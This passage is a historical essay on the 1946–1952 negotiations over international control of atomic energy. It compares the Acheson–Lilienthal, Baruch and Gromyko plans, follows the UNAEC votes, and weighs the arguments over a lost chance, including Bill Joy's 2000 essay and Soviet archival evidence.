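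The third change concerned mining. The consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease the deposits and dig the ore itself. Baruch said that the pattern of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. A memorandum that his delegation circulated in July clarified that the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium produced, but countries could keep running their own mines under its regulations. This was easier for mine owners to accept, but it weakened the simple rule that any uranium mine outside the Authority's hands was a violation. Inspectors would again have to check whether a lawful mine was declaring all its output.

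Baruch was also more specific than the consultants about when the United States would give up its bombs. Other countries would first have to agree on an adequate system of control, put it into "effective operation" and set up punishments for violators. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty required, and make sure the Authority had the full know-how for producing atomic energy. All this was subject to "our constitutional processes", which meant that Congress could still refuse. Baruch gave no dates, but he proposed that the Authority's charter fix the stages or specify how to move from one to the next.

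At a press conference on 20 June, a reporter asked Truman whether Baruch had been under orders to use the Acheson report. Truman replied that Baruch had stated United States policy at the president's direction (Truman Library, 1946).

### The Gromyko Plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative on the Security Council, answered on 19 June but did not discuss the Authority. His main proposal was a draft treaty of eight short articles, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces in a Soviet collection of disarmament documents.

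Article 1 contained the main obligations. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to prohibit their production and storage, and to destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any to destroy. Article 2 made a violation a grave international crime against humanity, and Article 3 gave each government six months to pass laws that would punish violators severely. A government that secretly built bombs would therefore have been responsible for prosecuting its own officials.

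The treaty would last indefinitely and any state could join. It would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five permanent members. The United States could thus have blocked it. Once in effect, according to Article 7, it would bind every state in the world, including those outside the United Nations.

The draft had no article on inspection. Gromyko separately proposed that the UNAEC set up two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to ensure countries complied with the ban, including through sanctions. His only direct reply to Baruch was that the Soviet Union opposed any attempt to weaken the Security Council's unanimity rule, by which he meant the veto.

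| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and mines them | The Authority has "dominion"; countries may run mines under its rules | No provision |
| Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns their product | No provision |
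| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | The Authority only | No provision |
| Inspection | Mainly of raw materials, with checks on licensed reactors | Similar, with free access for inspectors | A committee would study it |
| Punishment of violators | Not settled | Penalties in the treaty for five offences | Each country's own laws; a committee would study sanctions |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment for atomic violations | Kept |
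| End of American bomb production | The US government decides | Once control is working | When the treaty takes effect |
| Existing bombs | No national ownership once the plan is in full operation | Disposed of under the treaty, once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

American officials had little respect for the Soviet draft, but they disagreed about how to answer it. On 26 June Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" and an attempt to seize moral leadership while avoiding the real issue of inspection. He suggested offering to discuss control of every kind of weapon. In Washington, Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised against widening the talks this way. He also thought it unwise to take up enforcement yet, although Baruch had already made it the centre of his speech.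 He wanted the UNAEC to spend its time on what an international authority would do.

Gromyko's provision for punishment under national law drew the most obvious criticism. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier treaties against particular weapons and methods of war that had failed. At the end of July Gromyko said that his critics had misunderstood him. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed committee meeting that the Security Council could also act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. This filled a gap in the draft, but Gromyko meant to keep the veto, so the five permanent members would in practice have been exempt from Council action.

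### Bikini and the Atomic Energy Act

While the delegates argued, the United States was testing atomic bombs. On 1 July 1946 an American aircraft dropped one over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and on 25 July the navy exploded another underwater. The military had planned the tests months earlier to learn how the bomb affected warships, and had invited foreign observers, including Soviets. The first test came seventeen days after Baruch had offered to give up the weapon. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, argued that the test had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament.

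Baruch's proposal did not rule out such tests, since the United States had promised to stop only after the control system was working. Truman insisted that the control system come first. In July he wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

That summer Congress also settled who would control atomic energy at home. In February Truman (1946) had urged a Senate committee to act quickly and asked for a domestic atomic energy commission that could carry out any international agreement at once. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in late July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The act transferred atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. It also gave the government ownership of fissile material and provided that a treaty on international control would override any conflicting part of the act.

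Under the act's secrecy provisions, no one could share information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with another country until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, despite a wartime promise of continued collaboration. Wu thinks that the civilian commission may have reassured foreign governments, but that the secrecy rules may have made them doubt that America would give up its monopoly. The later disclosures in Baruch's plan now required a vote in Congress as well as a treaty.

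### A technical report and Molotov's attack

In late July Gromyko told the UNAEC's main working committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said inspection on the American model was incompatible with national sovereignty. The committee postponed further debate until a group of scientists from the member countries reported on whether control was technically possible.

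The scientists, who had decided to leave politics aside, reported at the beginning of October that they had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. The UNAEC later included their conclusions in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1947). The scientists were hopeful about safeguards at mines and most concerned about the plants that made concentrated nuclear fuel, because the product could go straight into bombs. The Soviet scientist accepted the conclusions only as "hypothetical and conditional", since almost all the information came from American publications and he considered it incomplete. The scientists had agreed only on technical feasibility, and Gromyko had never claimed that control was technically impossible. He objected to foreigners owning plants and moving freely in the Soviet Union.

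On 29 October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, took the dispute to the General Assembly. He said that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve an American monopoly of the bomb, warned that other countries would eventually answer with bombs of their own, and called for a general reduction of armaments. Atomic energy was by then part of a much wider quarrel with the Western powers. In the same speech, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, he accused British troops of protecting fascists in Greece and sided with India against Britain and with Indonesia against the Netherlands.

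Americans were also divided. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, and the columnist Walter Lippmann criticised Baruch's terms, but Baruch did not change them. In an October speech he asked why America alone should disarm "in the cause of good will".

Molotov made one concession during the Assembly's debates that autumn. He agreed that the permanent members could veto decisions in the Security Council but not the daily work of an inspection body. On 14 December the Assembly adopted a disarmament resolution that again called for removing atomic weapons from national arsenals but did not settle the order of steps or the voting rule.

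### The vote of 30 December 1946

By November Baruch wanted a decision. Three UNAEC members (Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands) were due to leave at the end of the year, and most of the current members supported him. The UNAEC resolved to report to the Security Council by 31 December, and on 5 December Baruch put forward findings and recommendations for the report. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow on 16 December (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). The next day he withdrew from the discussion, saying he needed more time to study the text.

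The text called for one comprehensive treaty covering a ban on atomic weapons, the control agency, the right of inspectors to enter and leave countries freely, and the stages of the transition. The UNAEC itself would decide when each stage was complete. The permanent members would agree not to use the veto to protect a country from the consequences of breaking the treaty. Several delegations tried to find wording that would achieve this without the word "veto", but Baruch insisted on a clear statement.

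The UNAEC voted at Lake Success, New York, on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, gives the result as ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko, who spoke first that day, objected that the clause on the veto contradicted the UN charter and asked the commission to go through Baruch's proposals item by item. He also repeated that the inspectors could take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu treats this offer as a 1947 amendment that Baruch failed to explore, but Baruch had resigned by then. Kihss shows that Gromyko made the offer before the vote, while Baruch could still respond.

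The Dutch delegate considered asking for a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much else the members agreed on, but he did not press the idea. Oscar Lange of Poland praised the commission's work but said his country would abstain because some passages did not meet the need for agreement among the five great powers.

UN records show that the December 1946 vote took place in the UNAEC, where no country had a veto, and that the Soviet Union did not vote against the report. Later accounts often state incorrectly that it vetoed the Baruch Plan in the Security Council that month. The UNAEC sent the report to the Security Council on 31 December with a letter from its chairman. The published record of a Security Council meeting early in 1947 lists that letter on the agenda. By then Belgium, Colombia and Syria had replaced the three departing members.

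The report that the ten countries approved also differed slightly from the plan Baruch had presented in June. It was based largely on American proposals, and the international agency would still manage the plants that made nuclear fuel. But the UNAEC stated that the agency did not have to own mines or ore in the ground. The report still lacked much of the detail, including any timetable for disposing of American bombs.

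Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. Baruch left on 4 January 1947 and said that Warren Austin, the American delegate to the Security Council, should now speak for the country on atomic energy too. Time's *Atomic Diplomacy* reported that Byrnes had never thought abolishing the veto was as important as Baruch did.

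### From majority plan to deadlock, 1947–1948

The Security Council debated the first report in February and March 1947. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that Gromyko now insisted that the United States destroy its bombs and stop making more before anyone signed a treaty on control. He compared an international owner of atomic plants to a company whose members would split profits by share. The council could not agree and sent the matter back to the UNAEC.

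There the members considered twelve amendments to the report that the Soviet Union had already proposed. One concerned the "disposal" of bombs, which in the UNAEC's first report meant taking them apart and using the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. The Soviet amendment called for "destruction" instead and did not mention the fuel. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger, since anyone who had it could build a new bomb. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, but would not discuss its control separately from the destruction of the weapons. The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

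On 11 June 1947 Gromyko at last submitted proposals on control. An International Control Commission would work within the framework of the Security Council and have an international staff. Its inspectors would periodically visit mines and atomic plants, examine their records, and weigh and analyse materials. They could carry out special inspections if they suspected a violation. The commission would also do research on peaceful uses. But countries would keep their mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and the commission could only recommend action to governments and to the council.

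The Soviet proposals were close to the scheme of national plants and international inspectors that the American consultants had rejected in 1946. They still went considerably further than the draft treaty of June 1946, which had no inspectors. The majority in the UNAEC objected that periodic visits were too weak and that the proposals would do almost nothing about hidden plants. This complaint had some basis. Gromyko's text allowed special inspections, but it listed a right of access only to atomic enterprises, which did not clearly cover a search for a plant whose existence the government denied. In April 1948 the majority formally rejected the proposals as technically inadequate.

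Meanwhile the UNAEC had worked out its own plan in more detail. Its second report, of September 1947, described the international agency as a trustee that would hold materials and plants for all member states. The treaty would fix how plants and stockpiles would be spread among countries, because the members thought this too important for the agency to decide. Twenty-one proposals dealt with inspection, including when inspectors would need a court warrant. These limits answered some of the Soviet complaints that the agency would have arbitrary powers. Ten members voted for the report, Poland abstained and the Soviet Union this time voted against. The Security Council, occupied with Palestine and the conflict between India and Pakistan, decided not to consider it.

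In its third report, in May 1948, the UNAEC declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The majority wrote that there was no point in working out the stages of the transition until countries had agreed on the principles of control. According to the Security Council's record, Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, accused the United States there of trying to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on abolishing atomic weapons. On 22 June the council voted nine to two for a resolution approving the majority's plan, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against. The resolution failed because the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, had a veto. Later accounts have misdated this veto to December 1946.

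### The General Assembly and the Soviet bomb

The dispute went next to the General Assembly, where no country had a veto. On 25 September 1948 the Soviet delegation proposed that the five permanent members cut their armed forces by a third within a year, that the UN ban atomic weapons, and that a control body within the framework of the Security Council supervise both measures. Soviet delegates also dropped their demand that the ban come first and proposed that a treaty on prohibition and a treaty on control take effect at the same time. This removed one objection to the Gromyko Plan but did not resolve the disagreements over ownership, inspection and the veto.

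On 4 November the Assembly approved the majority plan by forty votes to six, with four abstentions. The resolution was not binding, and Wu considers it more useful as propaganda than as a step towards agreement. The Assembly also refused to let the UNAEC stop work, and asked the five permanent members and Canada to look for a basis for agreement among themselves. They had not found one when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which Wu and some others mistakenly give as the date of the explosion.

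The test ended the American monopoly on which both sides' proposals were based. Any agreement to destroy bombs would now have to cover Soviet weapons as well as American ones, but the delegates kept repeating their old positions. According to the UN General Assembly's published record of its debate that autumn, one speaker complained that the Soviet representative had again quoted the Acheson committee's letter of March 1946 out of context. In November 1949 the Assembly agreed to suspend the UNAEC's work.

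The majority plan remained official Western policy for some time afterwards. According to a US government chronology reproduced by ICAAD, the Western powers still offered it in 1951 as the basis for controlling atomic energy, unless someone could devise a system at least as effective. The Soviet Union rejected the offer that November. On 11 January 1952 the Assembly created a new Disarmament Commission to deal with atomic and conventional weapons together. The next day the Soviet delegation proposed that prohibition and control begin simultaneously, with inspectors on permanent duty instead of periodic visits, but without the right to interfere in a country's internal affairs.

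## The view that a real chance was lost

In the summer of 1946, months before the UNAEC voted, some Americans were blaming their own government for the coming deadlock. The most senior was Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, who had been Roosevelt's vice-president until 1945. He made his case to President Truman in a long letter on 23 July, less than six weeks after Baruch's speech.

According to a note Truman wrote that September, now in the Truman Library, he had invited every cabinet member to send him a memorandum on foreign policy before Byrnes returned to negotiations in Paris. All except Wallace agreed with Byrnes's instructions, so only Wallace sent anything substantial. Truman told his staff that he had received "a great political document" and passed it to Byrnes.

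### Wallace's letter

Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, asked how American behaviour since the end of the war looked from abroad. He listed the $13 billion for the War and Navy Departments, the Bikini tests, the continued production of atomic bombs, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases across half the globe. He thought other countries must suspect America of "only paying lip service to peace at the conference table". He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not, and Russian bombers were stationed within a thousand miles of their coast.

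Wallace also argued that military superiority would soon stop protecting the United States. He expected several countries to have atomic bombs within five or ten years, because bombs cost far less than large armies. Once an enemy had enough to destroy the main American cities, having ten times as many would not help much. He thought fear would make everyone quick to shoot, and some incident would start a war. He had heard military men suggest attacking Russia before it had the bomb, and called the idea "not only immoral, but stupid", since the Red Army would respond by occupying all of continental Europe.

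On atomic energy, Wallace wanted a treaty that set out "a definite sequence of events" leading to international control. He complained that the American plan asked the Soviet Union to show its "only two cards" at the start. The United States did not know how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had, or how far Soviet scientists had got. Once it found out, it would decide whether to continue. Wallace also thought that Baruch should never have raised the veto, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and abolishing the veto would not help them.

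The complaint about the cards was fair, but Baruch had only kept the order set by the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which put the geological survey before the end of American bomb production. The journalist I. F. Stone had objected to that order in *The Nation* on 13 April, two months before Baruch spoke, writing that the report asked for "an immediate quid for a distant quo".

The Department of Commerce published Wallace's letter in September, when it seemed likely to leak. *Wallace Again*, a press report from Washington, noted his view that America should seek an agreement even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons. He thought the United States could take the risk because its bargaining position was much stronger. He did not explain why a government that preferred to stall would accept a better offer.

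Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Wallace and Baruch then met for the last time, and Wallace would not accept that he had misread the plan. On 2 October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account was either "misinformation or complete distortion". That evening, the Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported that he had accused Wallace of creating "confusion and division among our people". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had caused the impasse.

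Baruch and Wallace each had a point about stages. Baruch's delegation had already proposed, in a memorandum that Wu quotes, that the Authority's charter should specify when and under what conditions countries would have to give up atomic weapons. The United States was therefore not claiming a right to decide every step as it went along. But it never offered a schedule, and Wallace wanted one.

### What Acheson and Lippmann had against the veto demand

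Dean Acheson and the consultants had opposed fixed penalties before Baruch announced them, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. They had considered what would happen if a country broke the agreement, and Wu repeats an example one of them used during the drafting of the report. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to seize the Authority's plant and begins removing the denaturant from its fuel. He needs about a year to make a bomb. Before he finishes, the other members go to war with him using conventional weapons and attack the plant first.

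The consultants left this out of their report because they thought organising such a war was a matter for politicians. They evidently assumed that a serious violation would lead to war whether or not the treaty listed penalties. If so, listing them would add little to the treaty's force but could still put the Soviet Union off signing. Vera Dean, research director of the Foreign Policy Association, warned that Moscow could see the proposal as a backdoor attempt to remove a veto that the United States and the Soviet Union had both insisted on when they founded the United Nations.

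The columnist Walter Lippmann made a more legal argument on 20 June 1946. He pointed out that the United States was keeping a powerful veto, because it could refuse any treaty that did not satisfy it. Once the Soviet Union had ratified a treaty, it could not veto the Authority's everyday work, which the treaty would spell out. The veto could matter only if a great power broke the agreement, and Lippmann did not believe that any treaty could provide for that. He compared the problem to secession, which the American constitution did not say how to handle. He thought the only remedy for a great power's breach was war, and no veto could stop the other powers from fighting one.

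Lippmann also saw a danger that a majority of other countries might vote the United States into a war it did not want. He doubted that the Senate could commit a future Congress to fight. In December he added that no country would break the treaty until it had gathered allies it thought strong enough to win, and that by then nobody would care about the voting rules.

The *New York Times* disagreed, arguing on 21 June that a treaty had to protect the world from an atomic ambush and that the control agency therefore needed authority beyond any veto. Baruch's advisers had a related worry about their own country. Hancock thought it would put "a lot of a strain on the moral fibre of America" to drop atomic bombs on a country for breaking the rules, and he called this the crux of the issue. A Soviet veto would give a government that was reluctant to act an excuse not to, and Baruch wanted to remove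 that excuse in advance.

Lippmann was probably right that a voting rule could neither start nor prevent a war between great powers, but his argument does not explain why the Soviet Union refused to give up a veto that, on his account, mattered little. Wu finds a better explanation in the writing of Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department. He thought the demand to give up the veto suggested to Moscow that the United States meant to attack the agreement among great powers on which the whole post-war settlement depended. The demand also allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because Gromyko could defend the UN charter and spend less time explaining why his government would not let foreigners own and inspect atomic plants.

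### The case for a lost chance

Taken together, the critics' objections suggest an argument with three premises:

- The Acheson–Lilienthal report had solved the technical problem, because under its system no country could start making bombs without giving the others about a year's warning.
- The American monopoly gave governments a few years to set up the system while only one country had bombs to give up.
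- Baruch's penalties, and his attack on the veto, spoiled an offer that the Soviet Union might otherwise have accepted.

The technical claim holds up fairly well. The UNAEC's scientists found no reason to think control impossible, and the system could have worked without denaturing. Wu criticizes the Americans for relying too much on this technical work. While preparing the report, Acheson's committee and the consultants said very little about what the Soviet Union would need to accept it. They had good reasons to think their system would work if every major power joined, but they had not worked out how to get those powers to join.

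There were also a few years available, though fewer than Acheson's committee had expected. The time for diplomacy was shorter still. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the Baruch Plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union pursued a crash programme throughout.

Demobilization was meanwhile making the plan riskier for the United States. By January 1947, Bechhoefer wrote, so many soldiers had gone home that Soviet acceptance of the plan "would leave the United States naked". He thought this might explain why American negotiators never described the later stages in detail. If he was right, the chance of agreement was shrinking in Washington too, for reasons unrelated to Baruch's penalties.

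The weakest premise is the one about Baruch. The Soviet government objected to foreign ownership of atomic plants, to foreign inspectors, and to the United States keeping its bombs until control was working. Baruch inherited all of these features in some form from the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Department of Energy's account says that the Soviet Union was unwilling to give up its veto, but it attributes the Soviet abstention in December 1946 to the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb. The report did not prohibit the bomb at the outset either. Baruch could have dropped the penalties and still faced most of the same objections.

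Anyone who believes a chance was lost therefore has to say which plan would have succeeded. Acheson would have offered much the same system without the penalties. Wallace wanted a clearer order of events and a wider effort to learn what the Soviet Union needed for its security and to grant whatever was reasonable. Joseph Lieberman, whose 1970 history of the negotiations Wu draws on, suggested that America might have won a concession on inspectors by recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu says nobody can prove or disprove this.

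At least one complete alternative had been drafted. A committee of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a private foundation, wrote a treaty under which each country would run its own atomic plants through a national commission. An international commission would inspect the plants and share out raw materials. The veto would remain, but if any country used atomic weapons without the Security Council's permission, every other member would have to retaliate at once. The Endowment did not want to appear to compete with official policy, so it held the draft back until 17 June 1946, three days after Baruch's speech.

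The Carnegie draft would have met the Soviet objections to foreign ownership and to losing the veto, but it accepted the national plants and international inspectors that the American consultants had rejected. Its stages were much like those of the official plan, so Wallace's complaint about the two cards applied to it as well. In January 1947 the council of the British Atomic Scientists Association proposed something similar. It questioned whether the Authority needed to own every plant, and suggested that inspectors need only confirm that a mine or factory was not handling large quantities of uranium or thorium and was not a separation plant.

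The best evidence for a lost chance comes from the later negotiations. The Soviet Union gave up the veto over an inspection body's daily work, then proposed a control commission, and finally agreed that prohibition and control could begin together. The majority plan changed much less. The sociologist Edward Shils thought the Soviet negotiators rigid and slow, but he also wrote that the Americans had offered nothing comparable in return for the two most striking of these concessions. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that the United States should have answered the offer of simultaneous treaties by dropping its demand on the veto.

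These concessions show that the Soviet position could change, though not that the Soviet Union would eventually have accepted inspectors who could search for hidden plants. The United States made little effort to find out how far the Soviets would go, although its negotiators could have explored the offers without giving up any bombs.

### How Bill Joy used the episode

More than fifty years later, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used the lost chance as a warning about other technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual atoms and molecules. He feared that engineered organisms and machines could copy themselves and get out of control, and that robots more intelligent than people might replace humanity. An atomic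 bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought knowledge alone might let a small group cause mass destruction with these technologies.

Joy considered defensive shields and escape into space, and rejected both. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic choice, meaning not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The atomic bomb was his main example of what happened when people failed to stop. He found it striking that the scientists at Los Alamos had carried on after the defeat of Germany, although fear of a German bomb had started the project. Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the beginning, but Joy thought momentum was a likelier reason the work went on.

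Joy took his view of the Acheson–Lilienthal report from Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb. In *Visions of Technology*, Rhodes wrote that the report had "found a way to prevent a clandestine nuclear arms race" without an armed world government. Joy described the proposal as a form of relinquishment, in which states would hand over their work on nuclear weapons to an international agency. After the Baruch Plan failed, he wrote, American politics and distrust on both sides defeated other sensible efforts, and the opportunity to avoid the arms race "was lost, and very quickly".

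The word "relinquishment" describes only what governments would have done under the report's plan. The consultants wanted them to hand the dangerous work to an international Authority, which would have gone on making plutonium and studying atomic explosives. Joy wanted people to leave some dangerous work undone, and he proposed no international owner for the technologies that worried him.

Rhodes thought that Baruch had doomed the proposal by "burdening the plan with conventional sanctions", but also that Stalin's government would "almost certainly" have rejected it anyway. Retellings of the lost chance often omit the second point, although Joy included it. If Rhodes was right about Stalin, Baruch's sanctions made little difference to the outcome, and the chance had been slim from the start. Joy did not say why he still wrote of a lost opportunity.

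Joy also admitted that the situation in 1945 was "simpler than the one we now face". He wrote that nuclear technology divided reasonably well into commercial and military uses. Atomic tests were hard to hide, radioactivity was easy to measure, and governments could keep military research inside their own laboratories. Companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and Joy expected inspectors to struggle most where forbidden work looked most like legitimate work. They would have to check computer networks as well as buildings, and businesses would resist to protect their secrets.

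The consultants of 1946 proposed international ownership because they did not think peaceful and military uses were easy to separate. Joy came closer to their reasoning when he noted that ideas "don't need to be mined and refined" as uranium and plutonium do, and that anyone can copy them.

By his own account, the attempt of 1946 had failed under easier conditions than those he expected. His preferred example of success was the American renunciation of biological weapons and the treaty of 1972. He drew a lesson about timing from the atomic case. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discussed arms control, began in 1957, which he considered "roughly 15 years too late", and he thought an arms race very hard to stop once it had begun. He thought people were freer to stop than the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been, because nobody was developing the new technologies in the middle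 of a war against an enemy like Hitler.

### The replies of Max More and Ray Kurzweil

The philosopher Max More answered Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). The institute promoted the use of technology to overcome human limitations, including ageing and death. More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. To argue that it was unworkable, he cited the history that Joy had used: "We have failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons technology", even though that technology was terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He asked how anyone could then stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from working on technologies that promised enormous benefits.

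More credited a related objection to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy. Relinquishment required everyone to agree to hold back, and More thought it obvious that six billion people would not agree.

Joy could answer part of this objection. The Authority that was to own the world's uranium was never created, so the spread of nuclear weapons does not show that the 1946 plan would have failed if governments had adopted it. But More's example shows how hard it is to get governments to adopt such a system, even when the danger is plain and only one country has the weapon. Joy could not answer that by pointing to 1946, and he had already conceded that his own problem was harder.

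More also feared that responsible people would give up dangerous technologies while those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" kept them. He compared unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. The American plans of 1946 guarded against this by letting the United States keep its bombs until control was working, but that safeguard was one of the main reasons the Soviets refused. A plan that satisfied More on this point would have been open to Wallace's complaint about the two cards.

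More objected on ethical grounds that billions of people suffered from diseases that the new technologies might cure. Joy answered this kind of point in his essay by saying that people's material needs had a limit and that some knowledge was "best forgone". The consultants of 1946 had not needed to ask people to give up so much, because their plan allowed the safe uses of atomic energy.

In this respect the Acheson–Lilienthal report was closer to Kurzweil than to Joy. According to the Extropy Institute essay, Kurzweil favoured a "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would reduce the danger of runaway technologies without abandoning whole fields. More cited a similar proposal by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler to design tiny machines that would stop working unless supplied with a rare ingredient. The consultants had planned something like this for licensed reactors, which would have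 depended on the Authority for fuel.

More did not expect such precautions to hold everywhere, because less careful developers would ignore them. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to defend themselves. The consultants had also expected some governments to cheat, but they relied on early warning rather than faster development.

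## The view that no agreement was within reach

Richard Rhodes remarks that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected even the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and most historians of the Soviet bomb now think something close to this. Other historians are just as pessimistic because their research on Washington makes them doubt that anyone in charge there was offering a bargain Moscow might take. Either argument could be right without the other, since Stalin might have refused even a sincere offer, or he might have been waiting for a better one while Baruch made no serious attempt at agreement.

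### Stalin's programme and his fear of inspectors

Soviet spies kept Moscow well informed about the Manhattan Project, but for a long time the leadership did little with the information. Stalin, Molotov and the secret-police chief Lavrentii Beria felt no urgency about speeding up research even when the Americans were about to test a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

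Stalin responded to Hiroshima by launching a crash programme in August 1945, Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who worked in both American and Soviet archives for a 2008 book on the bomb and the Cold War, found that he made it his "problem No. 1". *The Nuclear Age*, Bischof's 2010 review of their book, notes that two Soviet military intelligence agents collected melted rock and a charred human hand from the bombed cities days before American investigators got there, which gives some idea of the haste. The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the Soviet programme eventually cost more than the American one in absolute terms, although the country was much poorer and had just been devastated by war.

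Stalin gave the order seven months before the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal report and ten months before Baruch spoke, so neither plan can have provoked it. The timing does not prove that he would have refused every plan. A government that hoped for an agreement might still have wanted its own programme in case the talks failed, or to have something to trade, and the United States itself went on making bombs while it negotiated.

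Stalin's attitude to the bomb and to foreigners is better evidence that no agreement was within reach. According to the historians on whom Zaidi and Dafoe draw, he was not much frightened by atomic weapons or an arms race. He thought he could catch up with the Americans or make up the difference with larger conventional forces, and he saw "scientific exchange" as a way to extract information from the United States. Amok Dispatch, summarising Holloway's book, adds that he did not expect a major war soon or fear an imminent American atomic attack. The American plans would have required governments to give up a good deal of sovereignty to escape an arms race, and Stalin had little reason to do so if he did not greatly fear one.

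He also opposed letting foreign missions into the Soviet Union to inspect or monitor. Inspectors would have learned where the mines and plants were, and the United States could have used that information to bomb them. There were grounds for this worry, since several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and American planners had great difficulty choosing targets there because they lacked intelligence. Soviet officials also did not expect an international staff to be neutral. The physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation to the UNAEC, thought that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice.

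### What Stalin and Molotov wrote to each other

The most direct evidence of Soviet thinking comes from cables between Stalin and Molotov from October to December 1946, when Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly and Stalin was at Sochi, using the cover name Druzhkov. They show that the Soviet position changed, and why.

Skobeltsyn had started the discussion on 12 October, when he wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" in the UNAEC and should take a more active line. He argued that its position was weak because the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, but Molotov did not propose it in his speech to the Assembly the next day.

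American officials and newspapers noticed that the Soviet plan had no provision for control. Molotov, the foreign minister, complained in *Cable No. 198* (1946), sent on 7 November, that the American press was "bombarding" the plan for this reason, and he suggested adding a provision. Stalin agreed two days later in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946). His only comment was that control of the atomic ban should be separate from control of arms reductions. Holloway explains that one would be permanent and the other temporary. Molotov then drafted the wording, which the University of Maryland has put online. The draft called for permanent international control "in the system of the Security Council", with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed to it on 27 November.

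The concession impressed some Western delegates, at least for a while. When Molotov also gave up the veto over the daily work of control, Sir Hartley Shawcross of Britain welcomed this as an important concession, according to a press report in Papers Past. But Time reported that after examining the Soviet proposals closely, Shawcross called them "snares & delusions".

Stalin was clearly open to persuasion, since in under three weeks he had approved a proposal for inspection that his diplomats had been avoiding since June. But Skobeltsyn and Molotov had both argued that silence on control was damaging the Soviet case, and neither suggested that inspection would make the country safer. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic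 monopoly, so they needed a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan.

Craig and Radchenko found a similar episode a year earlier, when Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate diplomat and former foreign minister, and made concessions on international control. They describe the result as a "semblance of cooperation", since Stalin could use the Soviet veto in the Security Council to block anything he disliked. This may be why Molotov agreed so readily to the American proposal at Moscow in December 1945, once Byrnes had accepted that the new commission would answer to the council. A 2009 review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, in Times Higher Education remarks that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". Litvinov came closest, but he obtained only a change of tactics.

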